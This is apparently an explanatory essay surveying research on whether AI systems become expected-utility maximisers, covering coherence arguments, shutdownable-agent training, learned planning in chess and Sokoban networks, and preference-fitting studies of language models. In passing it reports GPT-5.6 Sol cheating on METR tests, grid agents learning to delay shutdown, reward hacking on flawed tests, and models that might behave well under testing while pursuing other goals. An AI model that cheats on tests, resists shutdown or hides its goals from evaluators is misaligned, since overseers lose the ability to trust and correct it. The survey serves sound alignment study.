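The philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the threat of exploitation doesn't show that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. Obeying the axioms has drawbacks, and the benefits are limited if the agent rarely meets situations in which violations would hurt it. For example, an agent with 100 options has 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 groups of three that might contain a cycle. Checking them all could use more resources than it saves if nobody offers the trades that would exploit a cycle. Camara's theorem also shows that a fast method that violates the axioms can sometimes guarantee better results than any fast method that obeys them.

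An agent can also protect itself in simpler ways. The academic could refuse to deal with the dean after losing her first $60, or allow herself one change of contract a year. Either policy would limit her losses while leaving her preferences cyclic.

Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that companies have good reasons to want systems that pursue goals, but that loosely goal-directed systems may provide much of the value. A company may want an assistant that keeps working when a website is down, yet have no use for one that ranks every possible state of the world. It may even prefer an assistant that follows rules, because its behaviour is easier to predict.

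Even where pressure removes inconsistencies, it needn't determine what the agent ends up wanting. The academic can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and her favourite job will be full, associate or assistant professor depending on which she reverses. The dean's trades give her a reason to change her preferences, but no reason to choose one of these changes over the others.

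The argument also works only if the agent cares about outcomes. If the academic enjoys being courted by the dean and considers $60 a fair price for it, she hasn't lost anything by her own standards. Gustafsson rules out some replies of this kind by restricting which preferences can count as rational. In AI systems, training might remove a preference like the academic's, because an agent that valued running in circles for its own sake would score badly in an environment that rewards results.

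This argument is better than an appeal to theorems, and it fits how developers now train language agents. But it is an empirical claim about training, and is strongest within the tasks that developers score. Rewarding an agent for fixing a bug gives it a reason to prefer working code to broken code, but doesn't tell it how to rank fixing that bug against translating a poem for somebody else, unless it has to choose between them.

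Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for an agent that is already goal-directed, and thinks critics have often attacked a different claim. She agrees that the axioms don't make an agent goal-directed, and that the model has little content without further restrictions, because any behaviour fits some utility function. She still considers strongly goal-directed agents worth studying as a simple case, and compares ignoring them to trying to understand molecules without understanding atoms.

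Her defence works well for an agent with one clear objective. If a delivery company scores its robot only on parcels delivered, expected utility is a natural way to describe what the robot should do when a bridge may be closed. It is less clear that the defence works for a system with several objectives that nobody has weighed against one another. Thornley's agent could work hard to get a better egg or a better album, and never accept a sure loss, without a utility function that ranks eggs against albums.

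### Designing for incomplete preferences

Drawing on these criticisms, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that agents with globally coherent preferences, meaning a single consistent ranking of everything, are "not the only viable design target". Developers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are complete only within a context.

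A translation system of this kind could rank any two translations of the same letter. It would have no preference between translating the letter well and having the user close the program, so its preferences would give it no reason to keep the program open. Existing chess programs are similar in that they compare legal moves with great skill but do not evaluate options like hacking the opponent's computer.

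A system can represent incomplete preferences by giving each option several scores and never combining them. If one route is faster but less safe than another, the system ranks neither above the other. It prefers one route to another only if the first is at least as good on both speed and safety, and better on at least one. A delivery robot could discard any route that is both slower and more dangerous than another, and let the dispatcher choose among the rest.

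Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale. A programmer can restrict a chess engine to legal moves in a few lines of code, but a general language model has no equivalent list of allowed actions, and its contexts can overlap. If a user asks for help with a letter and then asks for a better version tomorrow, the designer has to decide whether still being available tomorrow is part of the task.

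Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to make agents willing to shut down. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown, and will then give something up to get it. Exact indifference would avoid this, but any small advantage to either option would end it. A preferential gap can survive such changes, so an agent with a gap between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to give anything up for either.

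Thornley and colleagues tried to train this into simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Their agents move around a small grid and collect coins of different values. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. With ordinary rewards, an agent learns to press the button whenever the extra time allows it to collect more. The researchers instead grouped runs into series and used the reward

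$$R_i = \lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

for the i-th run in a series. Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, and n counts the earlier runs in the series that had the same length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so repeating a length reduces the reward.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the first run was long. A perfect second run earns about 0.95 if it is long and 1.05 if it is short. The agent can't alternate, because it doesn't know what it did in earlier runs. The best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in each run.

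The researchers measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). A 90–10 split scores 0.47. Agents with the new reward scored close to 1 and also collected most of the value available to them. Agents with the ordinary reward almost always chose the same length, so they scored near 0.

Dividing by m makes this more than training an agent to choose at random. If developers add valuable coins that only a long run can reach, m rises too, so a perfect long run earns no more reward than before. The agent still has no reason to favour the long run, much as the extra dollar gave the owner no reason to favour the egg. But these agents faced one kind of choice in a very small world, and the researchers knew exactly how much each length of run could yield. In a real project, developers would have to estimate the best result achievable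 in an hour and in a week, and an error in either estimate would reward the agent for preferring one length over the other.

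## Does training produce optimisers that nobody designed?

Thornley's grid agents acquired their unusual preferences because researchers designed a reward to produce them. Most developers reward success at a task and accept whatever internal procedure results. According to a sceptical argument from 2022, this procedure may never be an expected-utility maximiser, because evolution produced capable humans who aren't maximisers, and no known training method selects for maximisers. Anyone who wanted a capable maximiser might therefore have to design it deliberately. Programmers can't write even a good image classifier by hand, and nobody knows how to design a maximiser for an environment as complex as the real world.

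Engineers can combine a search they wrote with components they trained, as they did for AlphaZero, which weakens the point about design. By looking inside trained networks, researchers have begun to answer the separate question of whether training alone can produce an optimiser.

### Reward and learned goals

Reinforcement learning uses reward to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that nothing in this process gives the model the goal of obtaining reward. He compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the model.

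Suppose a delivery robot earns a point whenever a sensor at the customer's door detects a parcel. Training might teach the robot to steer towards doors, to get rid of parcels, or to follow habits with no single aim. If the robot never triggered the sensor without a parcel during training, that behaviour was never strengthened. AIXI, by contrast, would look for the easiest way to trigger the sensor, because its search is designed to maximise reward.

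A trained system could still adopt reward as its goal, although this doesn't happen automatically. A model that can work out how developers will grade it has a strategy that earns reward on every task. Having reward as a goal would explain GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, but so would a narrower habit of looking for hidden test code. Turner's argument also doesn't rule out a trained system that maximises something other than reward.

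### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives an example of a learned goal that differs from the reward. A network learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. A network that searches for a route to the door gets the same score as one that searches for a route to anything red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second network would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of the door.

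The paper also explains why training might produce a network that searches at all. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose the learning algorithm can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. The algorithm can tune habits for particular situations, or it can find a general search procedure that the network runs in all of them. If a procedure that contributes x bits per situation costs f(x) bits to find, each situation receives

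$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The paper assumes that training will settle on the x that makes this total largest. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best x is 1, which leaves 990 of the 1,000 bits for habits. With 200 situations, the best x is 10, which uses all 1,000 bits. Each situation then gets 10 bits, compared with 5 if all the bits had gone into habits. The paper calls this a toy model, but it illustrates why a varied environment favours search.

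Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a short program that can solve any maze. Learning algorithms tend to find simple solutions, so a network might learn the general program even if it trained on only one maze.

Other features of training make search less likely to develop. Learning algorithms usually change a network in small steps and keep the changes that help. Half a search procedure may not help, so training might never reach a complete one, however well it would perform. A limit on computing time also favours stored habits. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which, according to the paper, was likely to favour habits too. That argument has since become weaker, because reasoning models use more computation when they run, writing long chains of thought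 before they answer.

The paper suggested that a network able to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated this using Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. The researchers studied the network alone, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Without the search, it still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

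The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. Each puzzle has a single best line of play. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one Leela will make after the opponent's reply.

The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. To find out which squares mattered, the researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then copied the values for one square from the altered puzzle into Leela's calculation for the original.

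The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Disrupting it in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

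These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they selected puzzles where look-ahead helps. The network had also learned from games that an earlier version of Leela analysed with its search switched on, so it may have learned to imitate a search that people designed.

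Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences about moves can override its look-ahead, so a network can contain a working search that doesn't determine its move.

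### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a cleaner test, because researchers have studied networks that learned it by trial and error, with no search algorithm to copy. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can push a box back only by getting round to its other side, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no built-in world model or planner and had practised pushing boxes onto targets for 250 million steps. The network has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which way a box would next leave each square, if at all, from the network's internal values for that square. The predicted directions usually joined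 up into routes from boxes to targets.

The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. It often replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate. The network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same stage of training as these routes appeared.

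A classifier can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal values to represent the long route. When the routes were for the player, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, the network used the long route in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

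Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had earlier found that a similar network had plans that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it had to push a box.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its routes in groups of values called channels, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, the network's success rate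 fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced success by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The researchers also used this knowledge to help the network solve larger puzzles. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

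This is strong evidence that training can produce a planner that nobody designed. But Sokoban suits such a planner unusually well, because the network keeps values for every square and each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pacman. They say it is unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

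Language models can plan as well, at least over short distances. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal values already represented "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", though this didn't rhyme.

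### Why general agents need world models

To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to make such predictions. Each task gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. Sokoban doesn't meet the last condition, because some pushes can't be undone.

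The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to achieve one of two goals in ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7, because these are the more likely results. From this switch, we can infer that the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

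In general, the estimate of a probability P will be wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate for the door is within 0.07 of the true value. On goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.02 even if the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible rate. So an agent that succeeds even occasionally at long tasks must have an accurate model of the common events it depends on, though it may know little about rare ones.

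Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved an exception for agents that pursue only immediate results, which can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state.

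Under the theorem's conditions, every general agent has a world model, so a builder can't save effort by choosing one without it. This narrows the gap in difficulty between an explicit maximiser and other general agents, which need an accurate model too. However, the theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, in principle without looking inside it, and not that the agent uses its model to plan. Developers could then connect the reconstructed model to a search procedure and a utility function of their own, but Richens and colleagues leave methods for large systems to future work.

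### How far is planning from a utility function?

The Sokoban network has a form of search and a rough model of how boxes move, but it lacks much of what an expected-utility maximiser needs. Each push in Sokoban has a predictable result, so the network never has to weigh outcomes by probability. Researchers have not found a component that assigns a number to every outcome. The goal appears to be built into how routes start from boxes and targets, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. This method works well for deciding where to push a box, but it provides no way to compare a solved puzzle with anything else.

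A system can also plan for many goals without having a single utility function. The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem gets a new goal with each task. For each goal, maximising the chance of success is the same as maximising expected utility, if success is worth 1 and failure 0. But the agent doesn't need a preference between achieving one goal and achieving another.

Turner and other researchers have proposed that trained agents acquire many separate influences on their decisions, each active in particular circumstances. A robot might try to deliver a parcel when it sees one and to recharge when its battery is low, without a fixed trade-off between the two goals.

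*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but adds in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The Sokoban experiments support the paper's claim that training can produce search, but they don't settle whether search in a more general system would serve a stable goal.

### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

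One way to look for stable goals is to check whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with several language models in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. If a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should point in the same direction on every attempt. If it is a "hot mess", its errors should vary. They split the error into two parts:

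$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

Suppose a model's code should pass a particular test and does so in 90% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9, which gives a squared bias of 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total error is therefore 0.10, and the error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

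With several tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them. It is 0 if the code always passes half the tests and always fails the others, but 0.5 if the code passes each test half the time, even though the average score is the same.

The main models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. These were 2025 models, well behind the best systems of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability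 the models gave each answer, and two other versions produced similar patterns.

For some safety questions, the researchers removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. These questions had no correct reply to measure bias against, so the researchers converted the replies into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how widely they varied. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently nearly every time.

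### Longer reasoning and larger models

In all these tests, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this pattern, because harder questions usually need more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The researchers found the same difference between software repairs that took more actions and those that took fewer.

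A second critic of the paper pointed out that this comparison still does not rule out another explanation. On some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one wrong answer plausible, while a longer argument could make several plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied mistakes because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Another result suggests that extra reasoning is not the cause by itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead mean that the model has run into difficulty.

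The effect of model size was mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 spent on them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions, but on the hardest it stayed the same or rose, though those results were noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias as model size increased.

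*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the forum user RobertM, argued that the paper's summary overemphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, became more consistent with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions, and slightly less consistent only on the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that the overall verdict depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the link between consistency and task length is much more robust than any link with model size. Hägele and colleagues' accompanying blog post now describes the relationship between consistency and model intelligence as inconsistent.

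Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, averaging nine attempts reduces variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results, but it could compare several plans before it acts.

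### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested directly whether a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. They used a hand-written program that finds the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly taking a step downhill. The height of the surface is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

where x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A determines how steep the surface is in each direction. They made the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, so it resembled a long, narrow valley.

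They recorded many of the program's descents and trained transformers of different sizes to predict each step from the current position, written as digits. They then ran the transformers from new starting points, with each predicted step beginning where the previous one had ended, so small errors could accumulate.

Larger transformers got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. If this holds more widely, a system that has learned the right goal may still fail at a long plan because it drifts off course.

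The experiment provides only weak evidence about real AI systems. The transformers learned to copy the program's steps, and nothing gave them a different destination to aim for. RobertM makes this point in a critique that distinguishes errors due to a lack of ability from errors due to a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. A small transformer that gets stuck halfway down the valley has a large bias, but it isn't competently aiming for the halfway point.

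### What error-incoherence leaves out

Error-incoherence measures the share of errors that are inconsistent, not how many errors a model makes. It can rise while the model becomes much more reliable, as in this example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Later model | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.91 |

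The later model's errors are less consistent, but its total error is about 18 times smaller. It would be much better at carrying out a long plan, which fits the rapid growth in the time horizons METR measures. The measure therefore can't show that more capable systems are worse at pursuing goals.

Variation between attempts can also be deliberate. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. A reader of the critique pointed out that a measure of consistency could wrongly count this randomness as noise.

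In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" authors agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author noted that the team hadn't studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for systems far more capable than people.

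The results may still be evidence about how capable systems will fail. Another reader argued that a system with a powerful planner and the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it would keep finding similar plans. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that a system is not of this kind. But a system that behaved well during tests in order to pursue another goal later would show no bias in those tests. One of the authors replied that such a system would count as biased because it would consistently achieve the wrong outcome. That is true once the system acts on its goal, but the tests can measure only the errors made while they run.

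Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. More capable models would then get better at earning the reward, but the reward would still differ from what the developers intended. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind. An agent rewarded for passing flawed software tests could therefore fail much more consistently than the models in their study.

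The paper includes a survey that its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranking coherence considered how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how closely its behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

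A reader of the critique observed that these questions cover different properties. A thermostat has one simple goal and a company like Google has many, so the thermostat could seem more coherent even if Google is much better at achieving its goals. The survey supports the view that intelligent entities rarely have a single simple goal. But it records people's impressions and doesn't show that intelligent entities are bad at achieving their goals.

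### Are optimisers too rare for training to find?

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what it does next. They state that systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. A line on a sheet of paper also has measure zero, because a point chosen at random on the sheet has zero probability of landing on it. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers without considerable effort.

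The critique answers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training adjusts the parameters step by step towards better performance rather than choosing a system at random, so the proportion of all possible systems that have some property is weak evidence of whether training will find one.

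An author accepted this comparison and said it was the point, because developers have to work hard for every useful property. But if the argument applies equally to grammar, arithmetic and optimisation, it can't show that optimisation is the hardest of the three. The claim also depends on fixing the objective in advance, since every system optimises some function of its own history, and it applies most clearly to perfect optimisers. For example, thermostats that hold a room at exactly 20 degrees may be infinitely rare among possible thermostats, but those that stay within a degree of 20 aren't.

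How much training it takes to produce an optimiser is an empirical question. The Sokoban network began to show signs of planning within its first 50 million steps of training on a single game, with a reward that a program could calculate. Nobody has a comparable figure for a system that ranks every outcome in the world by one utility function, because no known training task requires such a ranking.

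## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

A language model might rank outcomes consistently even though no training task required it to. Researchers have tested this by asking models which outcomes they prefer and fitting a utility function to the answers. A good fit shows that the answers are consistent, but not that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly or that it pursues the same goal in different tasks.

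### Fitting scores to a model's answers

The usual method is similar to fitting a reward model to people's choices, except that the language model makes the choices. Researchers ask it which of two outcomes it prefers, such as saving 60 giant pandas or adopting a new tax policy, and repeat this for many pairs. A program then fits one score to each outcome, so that a wider gap between two scores means the model more reliably chooses the higher-scoring outcome.

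The researchers then check whether the scores predict answers left out of the fit. No set of scores can fit circular preferences, so accurate predictions mean such preferences are rare.

Andrews reviews tests like these in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). According to that review, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. Some fitted rankings place people of one nationality above people of another, which no developer intended.

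*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. It used four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out answers on average and 88.9% in the worst case, compared with 50% for guessing.

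This is strong evidence that each model has a fairly stable ranking within each kind of outcome. It is weaker evidence of expected-utility maximisation, because every outcome was certain and the models never had to weigh one by its probability. The researchers also fitted each kind of outcome separately, so we can't use the scores to work out how many pandas a model would trade for a tax reform.

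Forcing the model to choose can also hide gaps in its preferences. A model with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to pick one. If it picks each half the time, the program gives them equal scores, as if the model were exactly indifferent. To find the gap, researchers would have to offer the egg plus a dollar and check whether the answers still split evenly.

### Order and irrelevant options

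A common objection to these surveys is that a model's answers depend on how the question presents the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested this with twelve models. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read each letter's probability directly from the network. For the other five, they relied mostly on repeated answers.

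Some questions offered the same investment twice, as A and as B. The researchers scored the answers by

$$1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

An even split scores 1, and a 75–25 split scores 0.5. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they strongly favoured one of two identical options.

This bias doesn't matter when the options are identical, but it could decide a choice between nearly equal options. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. After this correction, every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Preferences among three investments were rarely circular. Eleven models passed at least 95% of these tests, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 86%.

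The models did much worse when they were also offered a third investment that was inferior to both of the others. The third option should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. Every model violated the first condition to some extent. Google's Gemma 4 scored lowest, at 0.12 out of 1, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If a model had been choosing A over B 80% of the time, a change that large could raise this to 98% or cut it to about 21%.

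These models' rankings of investments are therefore more stable than the strength of their preferences. The spacing between scores in a fitted utility function depends on that strength. If adding a bad option can change the strength so much, the spacing partly reflects which options were offered.

### The effect of reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' decisions satisfied all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

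Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Buchanan and Foster's results look better, even though their models answered with a single letter. But the options in their study differed in only two numbers, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options before testing for circular preferences.

To examine the effect of reasoning in more detail, Tak and colleagues offered a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 a series of choices between a sure payment and a gamble. One such choice is $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With reasoning switched on, the model took the gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher. The researchers also fitted the utility function

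$$u(x) = x^{\rho}$$

and found that ρ was close to 1, so the model valued each extra dollar about equally. If ρ were 0.5, the sure $5 would have a utility of 2.2 and the gamble only 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the model would take the $5.

Reasoning probably helps because it lets the model work out both averages in text and compare them. This is a small expected-utility calculation, much like one an explicit maximiser would do, except that the question supplies all the options, payoffs and probabilities.

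The model still departed from the standard theory when the odds were unknown. It nearly always preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds and the same prize. An expected-utility maximiser could do this if it gave the unknown bet less than a 50% chance of winning. But suppose the unknown bet is on drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls. If the agent would also prefer the known bet to a bet on black, no probabilities fit its choices, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance.

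Older models also did well on some tests of consistency. In one test that Andrews describes, a model divides a budget between goods at various prices. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the model spends $10 on five pears. It could have afforded five apples, so it seems to prefer the pears. If the prices then swap and it spends $10 on five apples, its choices contradict each other, because it could have afforded five pears. A standard index measures the fraction of the budgets that would be left after shrinking them just enough to remove the contradiction, which is 0.5 in this example. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, above the scores of people in comparable experiments.

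GPT-3.5 was a weak agent, so consistent answers evidently don't require much ability to pursue a goal. Andrews also notes that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes contradictions less likely to show up.

Andrews proposes using such tests in training by penalising a model in proportion to its inconsistency. The developer wouldn't have to choose a utility function, because choices that fit any utility function would incur no penalty. This could make it easier to build as-if maximisers for the kind of choice tested. But Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

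### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

After fitting the models' rankings of outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. The same seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The researchers told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

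For each comparison, a model did the same task twice. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which output was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. They judged each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders to cancel out any preference for the output they read first.

The researchers ran the same kind of comparison for three other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the version named first won, leaving out ties.

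| Comparison | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a plea for effort improved the work in 25. The plea also made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, while the promise added fewer than two words, which could easily be chance.

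Several further checks gave the same result. A larger gap between the two outcomes' scores didn't make the preferred one more effective. The models produced no better work even when the stated outcome was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated outcome. Letting them reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

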